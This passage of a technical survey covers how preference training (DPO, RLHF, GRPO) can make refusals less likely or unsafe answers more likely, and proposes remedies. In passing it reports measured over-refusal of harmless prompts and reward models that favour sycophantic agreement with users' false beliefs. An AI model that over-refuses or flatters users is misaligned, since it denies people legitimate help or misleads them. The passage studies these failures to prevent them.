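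The method has a practical advantage in any case, because a developer can instruct a model to refuse and get a refusal in the model's own words, even for a prompt it would normally answer. Egida's attack prompts do the reverse and produce unsafe answers from a model that would normally refuse. A developer could combine the two to build a mixed pair entirely from the model's own text, although none of these studies tested this.

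### Selecting pairs from large datasets

Large safety datasets contain many preference pairs that teach much the same thing. To reduce this overlap, *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs one at a time. It represents each pair by the difference between the average hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, and favours large differences that point in directions the selection doesn't yet cover.

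From five datasets with 259,000 pairs in total, they selected 30,000, or 11.6%. The table shows the average attack success rate over four benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No safety DPO | 25.4% | 38.5% |
| 30,000 random pairs | 18.9% | 30.8% |
| 30,000 selected pairs | 3.4% | 22.8% |
| All 259,000 pairs | 2.3% | 25.6% |

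Llama benefited nearly as much from the selected pairs as from the full dataset, and Gemma benefited slightly more. The same number of random pairs did much worse, so the choice of pairs mattered.

Zhang and colleagues also tried selecting pairs only by the size of the difference, without regard to direction. The success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack, rose from 2.9% to 21.4%, and that of the WildJailbreak prompts rose from 10.5% to 25.5%. Their explanation is that this method picks similar, "easy" pairs with high margins, which provide little training signal. But they estimated those margins from the hidden states. Another version, which also ignored redundancy but ranked pairs by two size scores instead of one, had an average attack success rate of only 3.9% on Llama. The benefit of covering many directions is therefore less certain than the first comparison suggests.

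This finding is compatible with the CHES results. On SORRY-Bench, most of the sampled pairs had two responses of the same type, and removing the most similar pairs fixed a specific fault. In the datasets used for *DOG-DPO*, the two responses usually differ sharply already, so keeping only the pairs with the largest differences may leave out less obvious kinds of unsafe answer.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to filtering at all. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, they argue that similar pairs still contain useful information and that the problem is applying a margin loss to them. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, so a wider margin doesn't count as success if both responses became less likely. It then combines the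 results of many checks into a single update.

The ComPO paper reports better scores on general chat benchmarks, and its measurements on individual pairs are consistent with less displacement. When both responses in a pair are refusals, though, the check would still reward the model for making a safe answer less likely, and it doesn't measure which responses become more likely instead. ComPO addresses the problem that the margin can widen whether the responses become more or less likely, but someone still has to make sure that the rejected response is one the model should give less often.

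### What to measure besides the margin

A training team should track the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately for each type of pair. An average over the whole dataset could hide a drop in the probability of refusals in same-label pairs when training works as intended on mixed pairs. Once a judge has labelled the responses, counting the same-label pairs takes almost no work, and doing so before training would have revealed the problem in the SORRY-Bench data.

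It also helps to track the probabilities of a few responses that aren't in the training pairs, as Ren did with rephrasings. For refusal training, these could be reworded refusals and several unsafe answers to each prompt. A rise in the probability of the unsafe answers would be an early warning. These responses cover only a small part of what the model could write, so tracking them can't replace sampling from the model.

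The main safety measurement should come from answers the model generates to held-out prompts, before and after training, with the same sampling settings. The prompts should include both attacks and plain requests, since Mistral improved on one and got worse on the other. With 65 held-out prompts and one answer each, a measured refusal rate of 75% is uncertain by about ten points either way. That sample is large enough to detect a collapse like Llama's but too small to detect a drop of five points. Even if none of 300 independent answers is unsafe, the true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 1%.

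Judge models also make errors. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues checked Llama Guard 3, the model that labelled their results, against five human raters on 1,000 requests. When cases the raters found uncertain were left out, it agreed with them 78% of the time on average, while the raters agreed with one another 75% of the time. A team should therefore use the same judge for every comparison and read some of the answers, particularly when scores differ by only a few points. It should also decide whether it is counting refusals or unsafe content, because a vague, useless reply to a dangerous request may count as a failure to refuse without being harmful.

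Measuring over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, when trained on pairs selected by a rival method called SDPO, gave no unsafe answers on three attack benchmarks but refused 39% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested their models on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Refusals stayed fairly stable for three of the four models, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which was also the safest, refused over 20% of the prompts after training on nearly 4,000 pairs. When they added data from other sources and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 50,000 pairs, it refused up to 35% of the main set and 70% of the hard set. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen's refusals stayed stable even after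 training on 100,000 pairs. The amount of safety data that makes a model refuse too many harmless prompts therefore varies greatly between models, and a team can find it only by testing such prompts at several stages of training.

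## Whether a separate reward model and reinforcement learning avoid the problem

DPO learns only from the two responses in each pair. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the pairs train a reward model, which then scores responses generated by the language model, and the language model learns from those scores. An unsafe response that appears in no pair can therefore lose probability if the language model generates it and the reward model gives it a low score. But the reward model learns from the same kind of pairs as DPO, with the same kind of loss.

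### A reward model also learns only differences

A reward model often starts as a copy of the SFT model, with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, its loss for a pair is

−log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )

Yuan and colleagues point out that this is a margin loss too, with scores in place of log-probabilities.

A margin loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two logged responses, so both scores can shift together without changing it. With a separate reward model, this does no harm if the scores of all responses to a prompt shift equally, and developers often remove such a shift by centring the scores on zero. It matters when only the logged responses shift. Lowering both of their scores by 3 leaves the loss unchanged but raises the score of every unlogged response relative to theirs. The reward model has to score the unlogged responses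 by generalizing from its training data, and the loss for this pair doesn't measure whether those scores are right.

### The best model for a given set of scores

In reinforcement learning, the drift penalty is β times the KL divergence from the reference model, which is the average of log [p(y) / p₀(y)] over answers sampled from the model in training. It is zero if the two models agree on every probability and positive otherwise. The derivation of DPO started from the model that maximizes the average score minus this penalty:

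q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all responses. The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. For any model p, the objective equals

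β log Z − β × (KL divergence of p from q)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero when p is identical to q and lowers the objective otherwise. So q is the unique best model, and β log Z is the highest value the objective can reach.

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves q the same, as Rafailov and colleagues proved, because Z absorbs it. Dividing q by p₀ shows which responses gain probability:

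q(y) / p₀(y) = exp( [r(y) − β log Z] / β )

A response becomes less likely only if its score is below β log Z. This threshold lies between the reference model's average score and the highest score of any response. A refusal can therefore score higher than both the logged unsafe response and the reference model's average, and still become less likely.

### Two examples

Suppose β is 1 and the model has only three possible answers to a dangerous prompt. The reward model ranks the logged pair correctly but gives its highest score to the third answer, which is unsafe and was not in the data.

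| | Reference probability | Score | Probability in the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (chosen) | 0.60 | 1 | 0.513 |
| Logged unsafe response | 0.20 | −1 | 0.023 |
| Unlogged unsafe answer | 0.20 | 2 | 0.464 |

The logged pair's scores differ by 2, and the probability of the logged unsafe response falls almost to zero, but the total unsafe probability rises from 0.40 to about 0.49. The refusal also becomes less likely, because its score of 1 is below the threshold β log Z, which is about 1.16. If the reward model had scored the unlogged answer at −2 instead of 2, its loss on the pair would have been the same, but the total unsafe probability would have fallen to about 0.06.

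In the next example, the unlogged answer is worse than the logged one, and the reward model scores it accordingly.

| | Reference probability | Score | Probability in the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (chosen) | 0.20 | 1 | 0.659 |
| Logged unsafe response | 0.20 | 0 | 0.242 |
| Worse unsafe answer | 0.60 | −2 | 0.098 |

In this example, the probability of the logged unsafe response rises from 0.20 to about 0.24 because its score of 0 is above the threshold of −0.19. The total probability of unsafe responses still falls from 0.80 to 0.34. A developer who tracked only the logged response would wrongly conclude that training failed in this example and succeeded in the previous one.

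Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a general condition that covers both cases. The total unsafe probability rises exactly when the average of exp(r(y) / β), weighted by reference probability, is higher over the unsafe answers than over the safe ones. In the first example, the unsafe average is 3.88, against 2.72 for the refusal.

The exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores, especially when β is small. In the first example, the plain average score of the two unsafe answers is 0.5, half the refusal's score. Their total probability falls slightly, to 0.39, when β is 4, but rises to 0.71 when β is 0.5. Training with a reward model that scores refusals higher on average can therefore still make the language model less safe if the drift penalty is weak enough.

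### Whether reinforcement learning rules out bad solutions

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in early RLHF, excludes some bad models that DPO allows. In their counterexample, the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only training pair prefers the first answer to the second. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the second answer has probability zero, so a model that gives the first answer 0.1 and the third 0.9 minimizes it. PPO can't reach that model, because an answer with zero probability in the reference model stays at zero whatever its score.

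The argument depends on the third answer starting with a probability of exactly zero, but a language model gives every response some probability, however small. Any model that DPO allows is then also the best model for the reward function that scores each response at β log [p(y) / p₀(y)], and that function fits the pairs equally well. If the third answer had started at 0.01, a reward model that overrated it enough would have led PPO to much the same result.

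The drift penalty makes it harder for a rare unsafe answer to become likely, but the score lead the answer needs grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. An unsafe answer that starts out a thousand times less likely than the refusal becomes equally likely once its score is 6.9β higher. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.69 is enough.

In practice, PPO did better than this worst case. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the preference data covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some responses outside the data, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the right answers. PPO also outperformed DPO in tests on dialogue and code generation. These results don't show whether the advantage came from the reward model, the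 reinforcement-learning algorithm or the new responses sampled during training, though later work suggests it came mostly from the new responses.

### What sampling from the current model corrects

Suppose DPO has moved probability from a refusal to an unsafe answer that appears in no preference pair. The DPO loss doesn't measure this change. Reinforcement learning can correct it because it trains on answers the model generates, and a low score from the reward model makes the unsafe answer less likely. The more likely that answer has become, the more often it is sampled and corrected. At a probability of 0.30, it has a 94% chance of appearing at least once in eight samples.

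Reinforcement learning does little to correct rare answers because it seldom samples them. An unsafe answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples. The same limit applies to good answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, for a common reinforcement-learning method, the expected push on a correct answer is proportional to its current probability, so answers the model rarely samples get almost no signal. The Manacá model refused none of 16 harmful prompts after DPO, so such training would have had few refusals to reward.

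In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much fresh samples help. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs built from its own answers and varied only how often they updated the copy that generated those answers. Offline DPO used the starting model throughout, and online DPO used the current model at every step. They also trained the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates a group of answers to each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

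A reward model scored the answers to ordinary user requests, and a program checked the answers to maths problems. The two columns come from separate training runs.

| Training | Win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 58.7% |
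| GRPO | 75.2% | 58.1% |

In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO did at least as well as GRPO, even though it still uses a margin loss. Updating the generator every ten steps brought most of the benefit. In the maths runs, the chosen responses' log-probabilities didn't fall substantially, and adding a term that rewards the chosen response directly, a common remedy for such a fall, gave no improvement. So a developer can get much of what reinforcement learning offers by refreshing the pairs, although the experiments measured helpfulness and maths, not safety.

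### What sampling cannot correct

If the reward model gives an unsafe answer a high score, fresh samples make the problem worse. Each time the model generates that answer, training makes it more likely, so the model generates it more often and training reinforces it further. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) presents a guarantee that GRPO always improves on the reference model, but it assumes the rewards contain no errors.

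Lanchantin and colleagues encountered a known flaw of this kind. Their reward model favoured long answers, so the answers grew longer during online training. To limit the effect, they used a length-adjusted score to choose which version of the model to keep. Training on user requests alone also cut accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, though this may reflect the lack of maths problems in the run as much as any error in the reward model's scores.

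A reward model can also favour the wrong type of answer. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average. They then had a language model generate several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less common on the others.

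We can't infer a rate for unsafe answers from these figures, because raters probably recognize burglary instructions more reliably than factual errors, but the mechanism would be the same. In the idealized analysis by Shapira and colleagues, a reward model can learn to prefer one type of answer only from comparisons between the two types. Pairs of two refusals, which made up most of the SORRY-Bench data, would therefore give it no direct information about whether refusing is better than complying.

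They also show that the smallest correction that stops the unwanted type of answer from gaining probability is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of every answer of that type. In the first three-answer example, subtracting 0.36 from both unsafe scores would hold the total unsafe probability at 0.40. The correction requires a detector that can recognize unsafe answers during training, and the language model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Safe RLHF, which *BSO* describes, instead trains a separate cost model and limits the cost.

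### How GRPO sets its pushes

GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics, raises a different concern, because its penalties can cause displacement even when every score is right. Each answer in a group gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A constant added to all the scores cancels out here too.

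If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, and six out of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If only two are correct, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The downward push on a single wrong answer is therefore strongest when the model is usually right. As with gradient entanglement in DPO, that push also affects correct answers whose internal states are similar to those of the wrong answer.

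### Correct maths answers that barely gain

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this on maths problems in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, using two Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion. Each model generated eight answers per question, and the researchers kept only the questions with both correct and wrong answers. For each question, they applied a single GRPO update, measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers, and then reset the model.

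The correct answers to many questions became less likely in the DeepSeek model, and many became only slightly more likely in the Qwen models. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties and kept only the updates that make responses more likely, the likelihood of the correct answers generally rose much more, particularly on the questions where GRPO had helped least.

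The wrong answers to those questions were often nearly right. For example, when asked how many odd prime numbers are below 30, a wrong answer correctly lists the primes up to 23 but leaves out 29, and so gives 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes the whole answer, including the correct steps it shares with the right solution.

Deng and colleagues extended the theory behind CHES to groups of answers and used the resulting score to predict which questions' correct answers would gain the least likelihood. Of the ten questions it ranked highest, five or six, depending on the model, were among the ten with the smallest gains, compared with about two for random rankings.

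After full training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 41.1% on five maths benchmarks with GRPO, 39.8% with every penalty removed, and 41.9% with the penalty reduced only on the tokens that most resembled the correct answers. Across five training runs with different models and data, this last method gained between 0.8 and 2.4 points over GRPO. The largest gain came almost entirely from one 40-question benchmark, where the model got five more answers right, so the evidence for displacement is stronger than the evidence for this remedy.

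### Search agents that collapse

Displacement was more severe when models had to use a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions by sending queries and reading the results. At first, the likelihood of correct answers stayed flat while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, the likelihood declined steadily, although the reward was still rising. The likelihood then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded, and training collapsed. All four models collapsed within 300 steps.

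They repeated the single-update test at different points in training, with eight attempts per question. During steps 120–140, an update made the correct attempts less likely for more than half of the questions tested. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt, so GRPO was penalizing good searches for mistakes made in later steps.

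To test whether displacement caused the collapse, the researchers penalized updates that made a query or reply less likely in an attempt that had scored at least the group average. A small penalty weight delayed the collapse in one model from about step 200 to step 220, and a weight twenty times larger prevented it. With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter base model answered an average of 48% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 35% for the best version saved before the collapse under plain GRPO.

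This is fairly good evidence of a causal link, although a penalty for lost likelihood also limits updates in general, which could stabilize training for other reasons. Not all reinforcement learning has the problem, since PPO has stayed comparatively stable on the same kind of task.

### Flawed actions that gain

The opposite failure, in which a penalized response becomes more likely, has also appeared in reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that carry out simulated household tasks in text. If an agent takes a flawed action with probability q, and the action adds r to the risk of failure, the action's expected advantage is −r × q × (1 − q) before dividing by the standard deviation. This is negative unless the agent always takes the action, so training should discourage it.

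Yet some flawed actions persisted or became more common. The share of pointless repetitions that the agent chose in at least five of ten trials grew during training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between steps. Each prompt differs only slightly from the previous one and the agent has few actions to choose from, so an update that rewards a good action can also make a similar flawed one more likely. In a direct test, a single update on one action visibly changed the probabilities of others.

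The correction is also weakest when the flawed action is already dominant. With r at 0.2, the expected advantage is −0.05 when q is 0.5, but only about −0.01 when q is 0.95. So supervised training that makes flawed actions rare beforehand should help.

### How this might carry over to refusals

These GRPO experiments covered reasoning, search and household tasks, and none involved training a model to refuse. Displacement may be milder in refusal training, because a refusal and burglary instructions usually diverge within a few words, while a wrong maths solution can match a correct one almost to the end. Refusal training could be closer to the maths case for models that reason before they answer, since their reasoning can include the same accurate summary of a request before either a refusal or an unsafe answer.

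GRPO also differs from DPO when every answer in a group is a refusal. If the score records only whether an answer is safe, eight refusals all get the same score and an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. That avoids the SORRY-Bench failure, in which DPO had to make one of two refusals less likely. But it also makes the training signal weak, because a model that refuses 99% of the time gives at least one unsafe answer in a group of eight for only about 8% of prompts. If a reward model also ranks the refusals by quality, every group updates the model, but training then makes the lower-ranked refusals less likely, as DPO does.

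## Rebalancing the push on each response

DPO pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down with equal strength. When this makes both responses more likely, or both less likely, changing the balance between the pushes can make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Many alternatives to DPO change that balance, some on purpose and some as a side effect of correcting for length or adding a term to the loss. But the right balance differs from pair to pair, so a change that keeps the refusal in one pair from becoming less likely can make the unsafe response in another more likely.

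### The permitted range of weight ratios

Take any loss that depends on the two log-probabilities. Let d_w be the rate at which the loss falls as the chosen log-probability increases, and d_l the rate at which the loss rises as the rejected log-probability increases. A training step with learning rate η moves the parameters by

η × (d_w g_w − d_l g_l)

The model and the data determine the two gradients, so losses of this kind differ only in the two weights, as Chen and colleagues point out. The inner product of the step with each gradient gives the general formulas that Yuan and colleagues derived:

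change in chosen log-probability ≈ η × (d_w ||g_w||² − d_l g_w·g_l)

change in rejected log-probability ≈ η × (d_w g_w·g_l − d_l ||g_l||²)

For the refusal not to fall, d_w ||g_w||² must be at least d_l g_w·g_l. For the unsafe text not to rise, d_w g_w·g_l must be at most d_l ||g_l||². If the weights and the inner product are all positive, these conditions limit the weight ratio, d_w/d_l, to

g_w·g_l / ||g_w||² ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ ||g_l||² / (g_w·g_l)

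Below this range, both responses become less likely, and above it, both become more likely. Chen and colleagues call the range the disentanglement band. It always contains at least one ratio, because the upper limit is 1/cosine² times the lower one. The upper limit is four times the lower at a cosine of 0.5 but only 1.23 times at 0.9. If the inner product is zero or negative, any positive ratio works.

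With the gradients from the two-parameter example, g_w = (3, 0) and g_l = (1, 0.5), the range runs from 3/9 to 1.25/3, or about 0.33 to 0.42. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is above the range, so both responses become more likely. If the gradients are swapped, the range is 2.4 to 3, so DPO's ratio is too low and both responses become less likely. The table gives the changes in log-probability, divided by the learning rate, for several ratios with d_l fixed at 1.

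| Weight ratio | Chosen, original pair | Rejected, original pair | Chosen, swapped pair | Rejected, swapped pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | +0.33 | −0.14 | −2.54 | −7.89 |
| 1 (DPO) | +6.00 | +1.75 | −1.75 | −6.00 |
| 2 | +15.00 | +4.75 | −0.50 | −3.00 |
| 2.7 | +21.30 | +6.85 | +0.38 | −0.90 |
| 4 | +33.00 | +10.75 | +2.00 | +3.00 |

No single ratio suits both pairs. In the swapped pair, a ratio of 4 makes the rejected response rise faster than the chosen one, so the margin shrinks. A small step on one pair can't shrink that pair's margin when the weights are equal, but it can when they are unequal.

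### How common losses set the ratio

Yuan and colleagues worked out the ratio for several losses and compared the results with training runs on Reddit summaries. The last column shows the general trend for Mistral 7B.

| Loss | Weight ratio | Trend in log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, R-DPO | 1 | Both down |
| SimPO | Rejected length divided by chosen length | Both down, averaged per token |
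| SPPO | Somewhat above 1 | Chosen up, rejected down |
| CPO | Above 1, and growing with the margin | Chosen up |
| DPOP | 1, or more if the chosen response has lost probability | Chosen up |

The trends broadly match the ratios, although these losses also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio.

SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, which matters for refusals because they are often short. A 20-token refusal gets 10 times the weight of 200 tokens of burglary instructions. Whether this ratio is too high depends on how gradients grow with length. If a response's gradient grows in proportion to its number of tokens, 10 is in the middle of the permitted range. If the tokens' gradients point in unrelated directions, the total grows only with the square root of the length, and the middle of the range is about 3.2. A ratio of 10 then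 makes both responses more likely whenever the cosine between their gradients is above 0.32.

SPPO pulls the chosen log-probability towards a large positive number B and the rejected one towards −B. In the simplified form that Yuan and colleagues analysed, the ratio is

(B − log p(y⁺ | x)) / (B + log p(y⁻ | x))

Log-probabilities are negative, so the ratio is above 1 as long as B is large enough to keep the denominator positive. For example, if B is 1,000 and the log-probabilities are −100 and −120, the ratio is 1,100/880 = 1.25.

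CPO adds an SFT term of strength λ to a margin loss without a reference model. The term increases d_w and leaves d_l alone, so the ratio becomes

1 + λ / (β σ(−βm))

where m is the model's margin. With λ at 1 and β at 0.1, the ratio is 21 when the two responses are equally likely and about 85 when the margin reaches 20. The preference part of the loss fades as the margin grows but the SFT term doesn't, so CPO gradually turns into SFT. SLiC-HF gets there abruptly, because its preference part switches off once the margin passes a threshold. This helps to explain what Chen and colleagues saw with CPO. The two gradients overlapped little, which made the permitted range wide, but CPO often pushed the ratio to the top of the range or beyond, and both responses rose.

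*AdaDPO* (2026) balances the pushes on a different basis, the loss's sensitivity to each response's probability. Suppose the chosen response has probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02. DPO weights their log-probabilities equally, so its loss is five times as sensitive to a change in the rejected response's probability as to the same change in the chosen one's. Evening this out would take a weight ratio of 5. That ratio doesn't account for how the gradients overlap, and it would be too high for either pair in the table.

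### When protecting the refusal backfires

Developers usually add a term for the chosen response to stop it from losing probability. This helps when both responses are falling. In the swapped pair, raising the ratio from 1 to 2 shrinks the refusal's fall from 1.75 to 0.50. But the term does harm when both responses are rising. In the original pair, the same change increases the unsafe text's rise from 1.75 to 4.75.

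A joint fall is more common than a joint rise, which favours adding the term. But a joint rise is most plausible in a model that complies readily, and such a model most needs refusal training. DPOP is safer than CPO in this respect because its extra term acts only while the chosen response is less likely than in the reference model. Once the refusal is more likely than that, the ratio returns to 1. Both responses can still become more likely, as they can under DPO, but the extra term no longer contributes to the rise.

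*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) raised the ratio more simply, by multiplying the rejected response's term in the DPO loss by a number f, which makes the weight ratio 1/f. Lowering both log-probabilities by k doesn't change the standard DPO loss. With f below 1, the same drop raises the loss, because the quantity inside the sigmoid falls by βk(1 − f). With f above 1, a joint drop lowers the loss, and nothing limits how far both log-probabilities can fall. When Yang and colleagues set f to 1.05, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text.

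With f at 0.95, perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO, so a typical token in those responses was about four times as likely. Gains in answer quality were less consistent. Yang and colleagues tried ten fixed values of f from 0.5 to 0.95 and scored the models on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. Three of the ten beat DPO on Llama 3-8B, the best scoring 6.74 to DPO's 6.51, and none beat it on Qwen 2-7B. Low values of f did worst, because a weak push on the rejected response also slows the growth of the margin.

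For refusals, the drawback is that setting f below 1 also rewards making both responses more likely. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest how often this could matter. They computed gradients for UltraFeedback test pairs, using Llama 3-8B after SFT. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs. It was smaller than ||g_l||² for 81.7%, which means that a DPO step on any one of those pairs alone would make the rejected response less likely. For the other 18.3%, such a step would make the rejected response more likely or leave its probability unchanged, and reducing f would add to any increase. Some of these pairs may be harmless duplicates, since UltraFeedback includes pairs with two identical answers. The share could also be quite different in refusal data, since these are ordinary chat pairs.

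*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) also protects the rejected response. Its loss combines a margin term, an SFT term for the chosen response and a penalty that grows when tokens in the rejected response become very unlikely. The penalty is meant to preserve fluency, because a rejected chat answer is mostly good language. On Gemma3-4B, the full method scored 6.15 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.15 for DPO. The score dropped to 5.21 without the SFT term and to 5.74 without the penalty.

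When the rejected response gives burglary instructions, the penalty works against the purpose of the training. At the published settings, if the two responses are equally likely per token, a rejected token with a probability of 1% gets an upward push of 1.5 from the penalty and a downward push of 1.2 from the margin term. Once the chosen response leads by an average of 1.5 per token, the downward push stops but the upward one continues. Afanasyev and Iov tested only chat quality, so nobody knows how much this would matter in refusal training, but there is little reason to apply the penalty to unsafe responses.

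### Normalized gradients

A fixed ratio can't suit every pair, so Yuan and colleagues proposed setting it from the gradients themselves. Their normalized preference optimization divides each gradient by its own length before combining them:

step = C × (g_w / ||g_w|| − g_l / ||g_l||)

The weight ratio is then ||g_l|| / ||g_w||. This is the geometric mean of the two limits, so it is always inside the permitted range. The inner products with g_w and g_l give

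change in chosen log-probability ≈ C × ||g_w|| × (1 − cosine)

change in rejected log-probability ≈ −C × ||g_l|| × (1 − cosine)

Both changes have the right sign for every pair unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction, in which case both changes are zero. But the factor of 1 − cosine makes the changes small when the gradients point in similar directions. In the two-parameter example the cosine is 0.89, so both changes are about a tenth of what they would be with gradients at right angles.

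Yuan and colleagues proposed this method but ran no experiments with it. It would also take more computation than DPO if implemented directly, because ordinary training computes the combined gradient in one backward pass and doesn't need the length of each part.

### Reward calibration

Chen and colleagues built and tested a cheaper version, which they call reward calibration. It works with any loss that has the two weights, and despite the name it needs no reward model. Each training step goes as follows:

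1. Compute the two log-probabilities as usual, and work out d_w and d_l from the formula for the loss.
2. Measure the lengths of the two gradients in the output layer only, or in the last adapter layers if training updates only small added adapters.
3. Set the target ratio to ||g_l|| / ||g_w||, and smooth both the target and the current ratio over recent steps to reduce noise.
4. Compute α, the square root of the target ratio divided by the current ratio.
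5. Multiply the push on the chosen response by α and divide the push on the rejected response by α.

The last step multiplies the weight ratio by α², which brings it to the target. This changes the gradients of the loss but not its value.

For DPO on the swapped pair, the target is 3/1.118, or about 2.68, so α is 1.64. In the units of the table above, the chosen response rises by 0.22 instead of falling by 1.75, and the rejected response falls by 0.58 instead of 6. The margin grows by 0.80, less than a fifth of its growth under DPO.

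In training runs on Pythia, Mistral and Qwen models, calibration kept the ratio inside the permitted range more of the time, and the rejected response's probability more often fell while the chosen response's held steady. With CPO on Mistral-7B, though, both probabilities still fell together for short periods.

The table shows average benchmark scores for reasoning, knowledge and, except for Pythia, maths.

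| Model and loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, DPO | 26.91 | 28.77 |
| Pythia-2.8B, CPO | 29.17 | 29.53 |
| Pythia-2.8B, DDRO | 29.63 | 28.28 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Mistral-7B, CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |

Calibration raised DPO's score on Mistral-7B by 12 points, but mostly by preventing damage, since the baseline, presumably the model before preference training, scored 36.13. The uncalibrated model got 22.7% on ARC, a science test on which guessing gives about 25%, but 37.6% on grade-school maths problems, about the same as the undamaged models. After two passes through the data instead of one, DPO scored 36.84 without calibration and 36.93 with it. These results look more like an unstable run or a fault in the evaluation than steady harm from displacement. The best evidence that calibration improves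 answers comes from Pythia-2.8B, where the calibrated DPO model had a 70.6% win rate against the baseline on AlpacaEval. For DIL-BCE, which already moved the responses apart, the figure was 51.4%.

The method added about 3% to training time on Mistral-7B, no measurable time on Pythia-2.8B, and 18% on Pythia-410M, where training updated every parameter.

Smoothing has a less obvious drawback, because it replaces each pair's own target with an average over recent pairs. If training alternated between the original and swapped pairs, whose targets are 0.37 and 2.68, a heavily smoothed target would settle near their geometric mean of 1. Calibration would then leave DPO almost unchanged, and both responses would still become more likely in one pair and less likely in the other. Chen and colleagues also clip the correction using the current cosine, but the limits are centred on the smoothed target.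 A team that mixes refusal pairs with ordinary chat pairs might therefore do better with a separate average for each type, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Leaving tokens out of the margin

Another approach is to reduce the overlap between the gradients, which widens the permitted range. Since much of the overlap comes from words the two responses share, Yuan and colleagues suggested counting only the tokens that matter to the comparison. In their sparse preference optimization, the model learns a weight for each token, and only tokens with weights above a threshold enter the margin. A penalty keeps the number of these tokens small. They did not test this method either.

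In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler mask that involves no learning. They counted the tokens in the responses of 4,000 training pairs and dropped from the margin every token that made up more than 0.2% of the total. One such mask contained 50 tokens, mostly punctuation, formatting marks and words like "the" and "to". These tokens still serve as context for the model, but their log-probabilities no longer count towards the margin.

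Saini and colleagues found that the mask lowered the average cosine between the two gradients at every checkpoint they measured. The mask also seems to discard little useful information. A small reward model given only the frequent tokens of each response matched human preferences 51.7% of the time, close to chance. With the frequent tokens removed, it matched them 61.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for complete responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the mask had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.8% on AlpacaEval, against 49.7% with DPO. Saini and colleagues don't claim that masking removes gradient entanglement in general.

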